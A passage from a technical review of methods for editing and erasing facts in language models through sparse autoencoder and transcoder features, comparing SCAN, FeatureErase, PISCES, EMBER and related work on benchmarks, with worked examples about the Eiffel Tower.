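6. For each later prompt, draw a graph, select features in the same way, and compare them with the stored list. Apply the new vectors only if the two sets overlap enough.

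If feature *u* has the activation zᵤ, its old decoder vector is dᵤ and its new one is d̂ᵤ, the edit adds this to the model's activations:

Δ = Σᵤ zᵤ (d̂ᵤ − dᵤ)

Suppose a feature has a value of 3 and training changes its vector from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.5). The edit then adds 3 × (−0.2, 0.5) = (−0.6, 1.5). The edit adds only this difference, so the transcoder's reconstruction error never reaches the model.

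The overlap test uses the Jaccard index (J), with a threshold of 0.25. Suppose the stored list has 200 features and a paraphrase gives 180, of which 100 are on the list. Then J = 100 / 280 ≈ 0.36, and the edit applies. If a question about the Louvre gives 180 features with 40 on the list, J = 40 / 340 ≈ 0.12, and the model answers as usual.

SCAN corrects the language model's answers without changing its weights, so the model still stores the fact that the tower is in Paris. A stored edit overrides the old answer only when the overlap test succeeds. If the test misses a relevant question, or if someone runs the model without the stored edits, the model still gives that answer.

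The training step can also adjust a great many numbers to produce one answer. Gemma 2 2B's vectors have 2,304 numbers each, and the setting for that model is 200 features, so an edit that used all of them would adjust 460,800 numbers. Given what Hase and colleagues found, the same number of randomly chosen features active on "Tower" might work just as well. Liu and colleagues didn't include that control, so the success of the edits doesn't show that the pruned graph found the right features.

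### Why only the subject's features

An attribution graph for a fact contains features on every part of the sentence. In CounterFact prompts, about half of the selected features were on the last word, and more than three quarters were on the last word or the subject's last token. Liu and colleagues edit only the features on the subject, and they use an example to explain why.

The fact to edit was the mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, which is Dutch. The locality prompt was about the native language of Arend Lijphart, which is also Dutch and should stay that way. Both graphs contained the same two late-layer features. One promotes "Spanish", "English", "Arabic", "bahasa" and "Hindi" most strongly, and the other promotes "Korean", "Japanese", "Indonesian", "Vietnamese" and "Russian". Neither list includes Dutch. They seem to be features that prepare the model to name any language.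 Neither feature was active on any part of Stieltjes's name.

Retraining these two features to promote a new language could change the model's answer for Lijphart's mother tongue as well as Stieltjes's. The features resemble the "say a capital" features in the Dallas graph. The counterpart for the Eiffel Tower would be a "say a city" feature on the word "of", and changing it could make the model place the Louvre in Rome as well.

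Liu and colleagues then measured how well different selections of features tell a paraphrase from a question about somebody else. These are the average Jaccard indices between the edited prompt and each of the others, for 1,000 CounterFact cases in Gemma 2 2B:

| Features compared | Paraphrase, same subject | Locality prompt, other subject |
|---|---|---|
| All in the pruned graph | 0.251 | 0.300 |
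| Inactive on the prompt's last word | 0.312 | 0.160 |
| Active on the subject's last token | 0.509 | 0.153 |
| Both conditions | 0.491 | 0.118 |

Across all the features, the edited prompt was more similar to a question about another person (the locality prompt) than to its own paraphrase. This makes sense because the locality prompt shares the edited prompt's relation and old answer, and most of the features are on the last word, where the model forms its answer. With only the subject's features, the paraphrase was more similar. Liu and colleagues prefer this subject-only rule to the combined one, though the two performed almost equally well.

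### The results after 1,000 edits

On Gemma 2 2B, the CounterFact scores after 1,000 edits in sequence were:

| Method | Changes the weights? | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | No | 100 | 89.28 | 91.97 |
| MELO | No | 69.92 | 42.02 | 45.57 |
| AlphaEdit | Yes | 55.38 | 18.35 | 32.63 |
| MEMIT | Yes | 5.00 | 2.80 | 4.40 |
| GRACE | No | 100 | 0.37 | 99.80 |

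AlphaEdit is a version of MEMIT that restricts each change to directions that should not disturb existing knowledge. It still lost almost half of its edits. GRACE stores each correction under an activation vector and applies it only when a new prompt's activation is very close to that vector. It therefore does almost perfectly on the exact prompt and on unrelated ones, but almost never applies the correction to a paraphrase. SCAN is the only method in the table that does well on all three scores. Its results on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar, with generalisation scores of 98.25% and 86.70%.

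A reliability of 100% is less of an achievement for SCAN than it would be for AlphaEdit. Each SCAN edit has its own trained vectors, which later edits don't overwrite, and on the original prompt the selected features match the stored list exactly. The other two scores depend mainly on whether the overlap test makes the right decision. Liu and colleagues measured that separately on their first 1,000 CounterFact cases, and the figures are strikingly close:

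| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap test recognises a paraphrase | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| Generalisation score | 89.28% | 98.25% |
| Overlap test rejects another subject | 92.1% | 93.1% |
| Locality score | 91.97% | 92.95% |

Nearly all the locality failures could therefore be cases where the test matched the wrong subject. The features seem to contribute mainly by identifying which subject the prompt is about.

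A much simpler rule could do that on this benchmark. A program that applied the edit whenever the text contained "Eiffel Tower" would make almost no mistakes because, as Hase and colleagues note, the paraphrases keep the exact wording of the subject and the locality prompts are about different subjects. Testing whether sparse features improve on this rule would require prompts where the name is missing or different, such as "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars", which the published tests don't include. It's also unclear how SCAN would find the subject's last token in an ordinary conversation, since users wouldn't identify the subject as the benchmarks do.

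Liu and colleagues also continued to 3,000 edits and tested general ability on six benchmarks, including school science questions, arithmetic problems and the broad knowledge test MMLU. With SCAN, the model's scores stayed at about their original level on all six, while with MEMIT and RECT, another method that changes weights, they fell towards zero after 2,000 edits. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that SCAN's edits are harmless, because the overlap test should find no match on an arithmetic problem, leaving the original model to answer it.

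SCAN requires extra storage and computing time. If each edit on Gemma 2 2B used all 200 features, 1,000 edits would take up 461 million numbers, roughly a sixth of the size of the model. SCAN must also build an attribution graph for each new question before the model can answer. Storage can also be a problem for methods that don't use sparse features. *LadderEdit* (2026) keeps a separate LoRA update for each edit and compresses the collection, and its results likewise depend on selecting the right stored edit. SCAN's feature lists are also specific to one set of transcoders, and a retrained set might lack many of the listed features.

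### Editing the tower without editing the link

SCAN ties its edit to the Eiffel Tower. It does not change the features that represent a request for a city, and nothing in the edit represents the relation "is in". This causes a problem when somebody asks a different question about the same building.

These models process text from left to right, so the same features are active on "Tower", with the same values, in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by". The two lists can differ only because pruning keeps the features that influence each answer. If pruning keeps most of the same features for both prompts, the overlap test will apply the Rome edit to the question about the designer.

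Even then the answer might not change, because the new vectors could alter only the tower's city, but the training objective doesn't encourage this. ROME's objective includes a term to preserve the model's predictions about what the Eiffel Tower is, whereas SCAN's only rewards making the new answer likely on the edited prompt. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME damages many of the subject's other facts even with this term. Their relation-specificity questions would be an obvious test for SCAN, which so far has results only on benchmarks that don't include them systematically.

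Liu and colleagues give "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes was born in" as an example of a rephrased prompt about his mother tongue. The correct completion is a place, not a language, so an edit to his mother tongue shouldn't determine it. If a test counts such prompts as paraphrases, a method can score well on generalisation without distinguishing between relations.

Fact editing is generally weak on questions that ask for the edited fact in reverse. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits are directional. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) built a benchmark for reversed questions and found serious failures in most of the methods it tested. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables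 consistent model editing* (2025) describes the problem as affecting all editing algorithms.

Liu and colleagues report no reversed questions, but SCAN's design makes the outcome fairly predictable. "The most famous landmark in Paris is" doesn't contain the tower's name, so the features on its subject should have little in common with the stored list. These are the likely results of moving the tower to Rome with SCAN, none of which anyone has tested:

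| Prompt | Consistent answer | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | Rome | Rome |
| "The Louvre is in the city of" | Paris | Paris |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" | Italy | Uncertain |
| "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" | Gustave Eiffel's engineers | Uncertain, because the edit may apply |
| "The most famous landmark in Paris is" | The Louvre, for example | The Eiffel Tower |

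The model could even contradict itself within a paragraph. It might first name the Eiffel Tower as the most famous landmark in Paris. Once the name was in the text, the edit could take effect and make the model say the tower is in Rome.

An independent test would be valuable, but none seems to have appeared yet. SCAN may be the only editor published in 2026 that writes new facts through sparse features. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does address the reverse direction, but without sparse features. It builds keys from both sides of a statement and installs both. It works on diffusion language models, which fill in missing words anywhere in a text rather than writing from left to right.

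Making a similar change with SCAN would take three separate edits. One would link the Eiffel Tower to Rome, another would link "Rome" to the tower when the question is about landmarks, and a third would stop "Paris" from leading to the tower. SCAN needs a target answer to train towards, but the third edit has no obvious one because, without the tower, the most famous landmark in Paris could be the Louvre, Notre-Dame or the Arc de Triomphe.

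## Erasing facts through sparse features

Rewriting a fact gives the model a new answer, such as Rome for the Eiffel Tower's location, while erasing a fact only removes the old answer. After erasure, the model should no longer complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but it still has to output something. A model trained without any text about the tower would likely spread its probability over several cities, based on the name. A researcher might also accept "I don't know".

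Erasure has no target answer, so any answer other than Paris counts as a success, even gibberish. This makes reliability much easier to achieve than in rewriting, so locality, the check on other facts, matters more.

### Features and neurons as units of a fact

Before trying to erase facts, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Knowledge Microscope* whether SAE features are better units for studying facts than MLP neurons. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B and facts from nearly 40 relations. A few facts concern landmarks, such as the Al-Rifa'i Mosque being in Cairo, but the researchers don't report separate results for them.

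They chose features by activity. For each fact, they kept every feature whose activation was more than 30% of the highest activation of any feature in any layer. For neurons, they used an existing method that estimates how much each one contributes to the answer's probability. They then set the chosen units to zero and measured the relative drop:

ΔProb = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

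If "Cairo" fell from 0.80 to 0.12, ΔProb would be 0.85. The averages were:

| Units ablated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Features of the MLP's activations | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The second row is the fairest comparison with neurons, because the residual stream also contains everything that earlier layers have added. The features still have a clear advantage there, but part of it may come from the SAE's reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues ablated features in the SAE's reconstruction but compared the result with the original model, so the measured effect of ablating features includes any harm from that error.

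Ablating just the most active feature after the MLP lowered the probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as ablating one neuron. But the most active feature on a prompt may have little to do with the particular fact, as in the Kobe Bryant example. Chen and colleagues did not test whether ablating the same features also erased other facts.

Another test of selectivity used the features and neurons associated with five relations, including official language, employer and location. Each test set contained 2,591 facts, and the share from these relations rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The features' average activation rose steadily with this share. The neurons were already active at 0%, and their activation changed little above 60%. In Gemma 2 2B, average activation rose by 11.4 standard deviations for features and 6.9 for neurons between 0% and 100%. Between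 80% and 100%, it rose by 1.6 for features and 0.6 for neurons.

Features therefore separate related from unrelated facts better than neurons do, but only for whole groups of facts. A feature that responded to every statement about location would do well on this test, but it wouldn't distinguish a park in Manchester from one in Leeds, so erasing it would affect both.

### FeatureErase and invented phone numbers

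To test erasure, Chen and colleagues made up 1,500 private facts (phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses) and wrote six versions of each. They fine-tuned the two Gemma models on these facts, then tried to erase the facts with a method called FeatureErase.

FeatureErase uses features to choose which weights in the MLP's output matrix to set to zero. A feature's decoder vector has one number for each neuron in the MLP, and the method zeroes weights for every neuron whose number exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. The researchers describe this as more precise than deleting neurons because it removes only selected weights. However, their formula zeroes the neuron's whole column of the matrix, which contains all of its output weights. If the formula is right, FeatureErase is a different way of choosing which neurons to delete.

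The alternative they tested was to delete the neurons found by the earlier neuron-based method:

| | FeatureErase, 2B | Neurons, 2B | FeatureErase, 9B | Neurons, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: private fact no longer given | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Generalisation: same, with other wordings | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Locality: unrelated questions still correct | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

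FeatureErase was better than neuron deletion on every measure, and it changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict ordinary text, only about a third as much. But a locality of 0.60 means the model still got 40% of the unrelated questions wrong. Neuron deletion was also a very weak baseline. After it was applied to the 2B model, the model failed on 81% of the unrelated questions and only 62% of the private ones. Chen and colleagues did not compare FeatureErase with editors such as MEMIT or with fine-tuning methods designed for unlearning. They also erased facts that the model had only just learned, which may be easier to remove than a fact it has read thousands of times, such as where the Eiffel Tower is.

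### Pushing features below zero

In an earlier paper, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried, without changing the weights, to make two small Gemma models unable to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, because a guessing model would almost never do this.

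One example used a feature for evolution and natural selection and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. When the feature was instead clamped to negative values wherever it was active, the right answer began to lose probability between −10 and −15, and at around −20 the model chose one of the wrong answers with a probability above 99%.

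A model that had lost the knowledge should be unsure, so this confidence in a wrong answer looks more like the effect of a strong push than of missing information. Farrell and colleagues recognised that an intervention might either destroy knowledge or replace it, and they found it unclear which was easier or more desirable. When they reordered the answer options, the model got 19 of the 24 versions wrong.

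They also clamped 10 to 50 features at once in Gemma 2 2B and compared the result with RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's activations on text about the unwanted topic. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE method did more harm to the model's answers about history, geography and other unrelated subjects, but less to its prediction of ordinary web text. They concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete with fine-tuning.

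In one control, Farrell and colleagues kept the original features as detectors but, whenever one was active, pushed the model in the direction of a random feature instead. This worked much less well in Gemma 2 2B, so the biology directions themselves mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. The features in that model apparently only identified the topic, and any large disturbance was enough to disrupt the answer. Farrell and colleagues say that the knowledge remains in the weights.

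### Erasing a concept from the weights

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to make a permanent change. Their method, PISCES, relies on the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum:

MLP output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activity of neuron *i* and vᵢ is the fixed vector that it writes. An SAE trained on MLP outputs can also be applied to the individual vectors. To erase a concept, PISCES works in four steps:

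1. Find features that promote or suppress words related to the concept, and check them by hand.
2. Encode every vᵢ with the SAE to see how much of each feature it contains.
3. Select the neurons where one of the concept's features is strong relative to its maximum across all neurons.
4. Set the feature to a negative value in those vectors, decode them, and put the new vectors into the model.

Suppose a "Paris" feature has a value of 4 in one neuron and a maximum of 5 across all neurons. With an edit strength of 4, its new value in that neuron is −4 × 5 = −20. When the neuron's activity is 0.5, it used to add 2 units of the Paris direction, and now it subtracts 10. The change is permanent, but it is still partly suppression, because the neuron now counteracts any other part of the model that adds the Paris direction.

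Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and the Republic of Ireland. They asked open questions about the erased concept and about similar topics. To see whether the knowledge would return, they then fine-tuned the model on text about the concept after removing anything that answered the test questions. If the model relearned the answers anyway, it must still have contained some of the information. In the table, 100 is the unedited model's accuracy:

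| | Erased concept, Gemma 2 2B | Similar topics | Concept after fine-tuning | Erased concept, Llama 3.1 8B | Similar topics | Concept after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU gave almost identical results before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning then restored nearly all of the erased knowledge in the model edited with RMU, but only about two thirds in the model edited with PISCES. On Gemma, MEMIT prevented recovery as well as PISCES did, but it also destroyed much of the model's knowledge of similar topics.

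PISCES worked best when the SAE had clear features for the concept, as it did for the Republic of Ireland, and worst when it didn't, as for uranium. It also erases whole concepts rather than single facts. Erasing Paris might stop the model from placing the Eiffel Tower there, but it would presumably also remove the facts that the Louvre and the Seine are in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France. None of these results shows that PISCES could remove one landmark's location without removing the other facts.

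### Features for known and unknown entities

A model can also fail to answer because something prevents it from using what it knows. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that seem to be involved in this. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity was "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they computed

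separation = share of known entities where it is active − share of unknown entities where it is active

and the reverse for features that mark unknown entities. They measured activity on the last token of the name and picked the features that did well on all four types. The best ones were in the middle layers. The unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

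Steering the chat version of the model with this feature made it decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Without steering, it declined only some. Steering with the known-entity feature had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. In one example, it made the model claim that Wilson Brown was a professional baseball player and give a date of birth.

The most relevant result for erasure is an example about LeBron James. When asked where he was born, the model correctly answered Akron, Ohio, but with the unknown-entity feature turned up, it replied that it couldn't provide such personal details. No weights had changed, so the model had not lost the fact. This is only one example, and the refusal rates are for unknown entities, so the experiment doesn't show how often steering would make the model decline to answer about famous ones. The steering was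 strong, at about twice the typical length of the residual-stream vector, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In Gemma 2, steering with the unknown-entity feature made the attention heads that retrieve facts attend less to the entity's name, even when the entity was known. This suggests that the vector at "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" could still contain Paris, but less of that information would reach the end of the sentence.

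The main doubt about erasure is therefore that a method could appear to have removed a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is when it has only made the model treat the tower as unfamiliar.

### Telling suppression from removal

Testing with paraphrases detects only the shallowest suppression, where the model has stopped responding to one particular wording. A model that treats the tower as unfamiliar will also fail on every paraphrase. A high generalisation score like that of FeatureErase could therefore result from either erasing the fact or making the model treat the tower as unfamiliar.

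Multiple choice is harder to pass, because a model that doesn't produce an answer may still recognise it. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, used both formats to erase 18 concepts. They also tested a new method, EMBER, which changes the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. EMBER breaks these vectors into shared components and subtracts those that belong to the concept. It can be added to other methods, including CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress SAE features, and SNMF, which edits the MLPs using a different way of finding features. These are some of their results on Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

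| | Open questions | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 67.1 | 84.4 | – |
| CRISP | 4.8 | 36.9 | 76 |
| RMU | 4.2 | 22.8 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 8.1 | 22.2 | 47 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 6.7 | 29.1 | 35 |

With CRISP, the model could hardly answer open questions but could still pick out some of the right answers on multiple choice, where guessing would give 25%. With RMU, it showed no sign of the knowledge in either format, yet fine-tuning on related text brought its accuracy back to 70%, so chance-level performance on multiple choice doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

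Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of these main results because it aims to suppress what a model writes in open answers and does poorly on multiple choice. This concession is credible because two of them had helped to develop PISCES. This weakness also means that the low scores on open questions in the original study make PISCES look more effective than it is.

SNMF with EMBER regained only 6 points, which is the best evidence here that a method removed something. But the edit covers only English tokens, and Suslik and colleagues expect the concept to remain accessible in other languages. Landmarks may also be a problem, because Llama splits "Eiffel" into fragments whose embeddings probably contain little about Paris to subtract.

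Fine-tuning is a fair test of erasure only if it can change whatever blocks the answer. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIA, which trains a simple classifier on SAE features to detect when a model is moving into a forbidden topic. If the classifier's score passes a threshold, the reply becomes "I don't know". Like SCAN, ARIA leaves the model's weights unchanged. Three attempts to recover the knowledge, some by changing the weights and others by changing how the model picks its words, changed the amount of forgetting by less than 1%. This shows that the detector is hard to evade, but anyone who ran the model without it would recover all the knowledge immediately.

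Reversed questions test something slightly different. A model might forget where the Eiffel Tower is and still name it as a landmark in Paris. That wouldn't prove that the erased direction survives, but it would show that the link between the two entities does. The four studies that tried to erase knowledge and measured the result without a detector ran these tests:

| | Other wordings | Reversed questions | Multiple choice | Recovery after fine-tuning |
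|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | A few open prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Many open questions | Not separately | No | Yes |
| Suslik and colleagues | Many open questions | Not separately | Yes | Yes |

SAE features can also be used to test whether a model has forgotten something. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses an SAE to find features specific to the class of data that a model was supposed to forget, then steers with them to see whether this restores what was forgotten. This test could mislead when applied to a fact, because steering with a "Paris" feature could make a model say "Paris" even if it had never learned about the Eiffel Tower.

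A safer test would use a feature that doesn't contain the answer. After erasing the tower's location, a researcher could ablate the unknown-entity feature on the word "Tower" and repeat the question. If the model output "Paris", the edit would have only blocked the fact. If it confidently gave another city, much as it produced a made-up career for Wilson Brown, that would be consistent with the fact having been removed.
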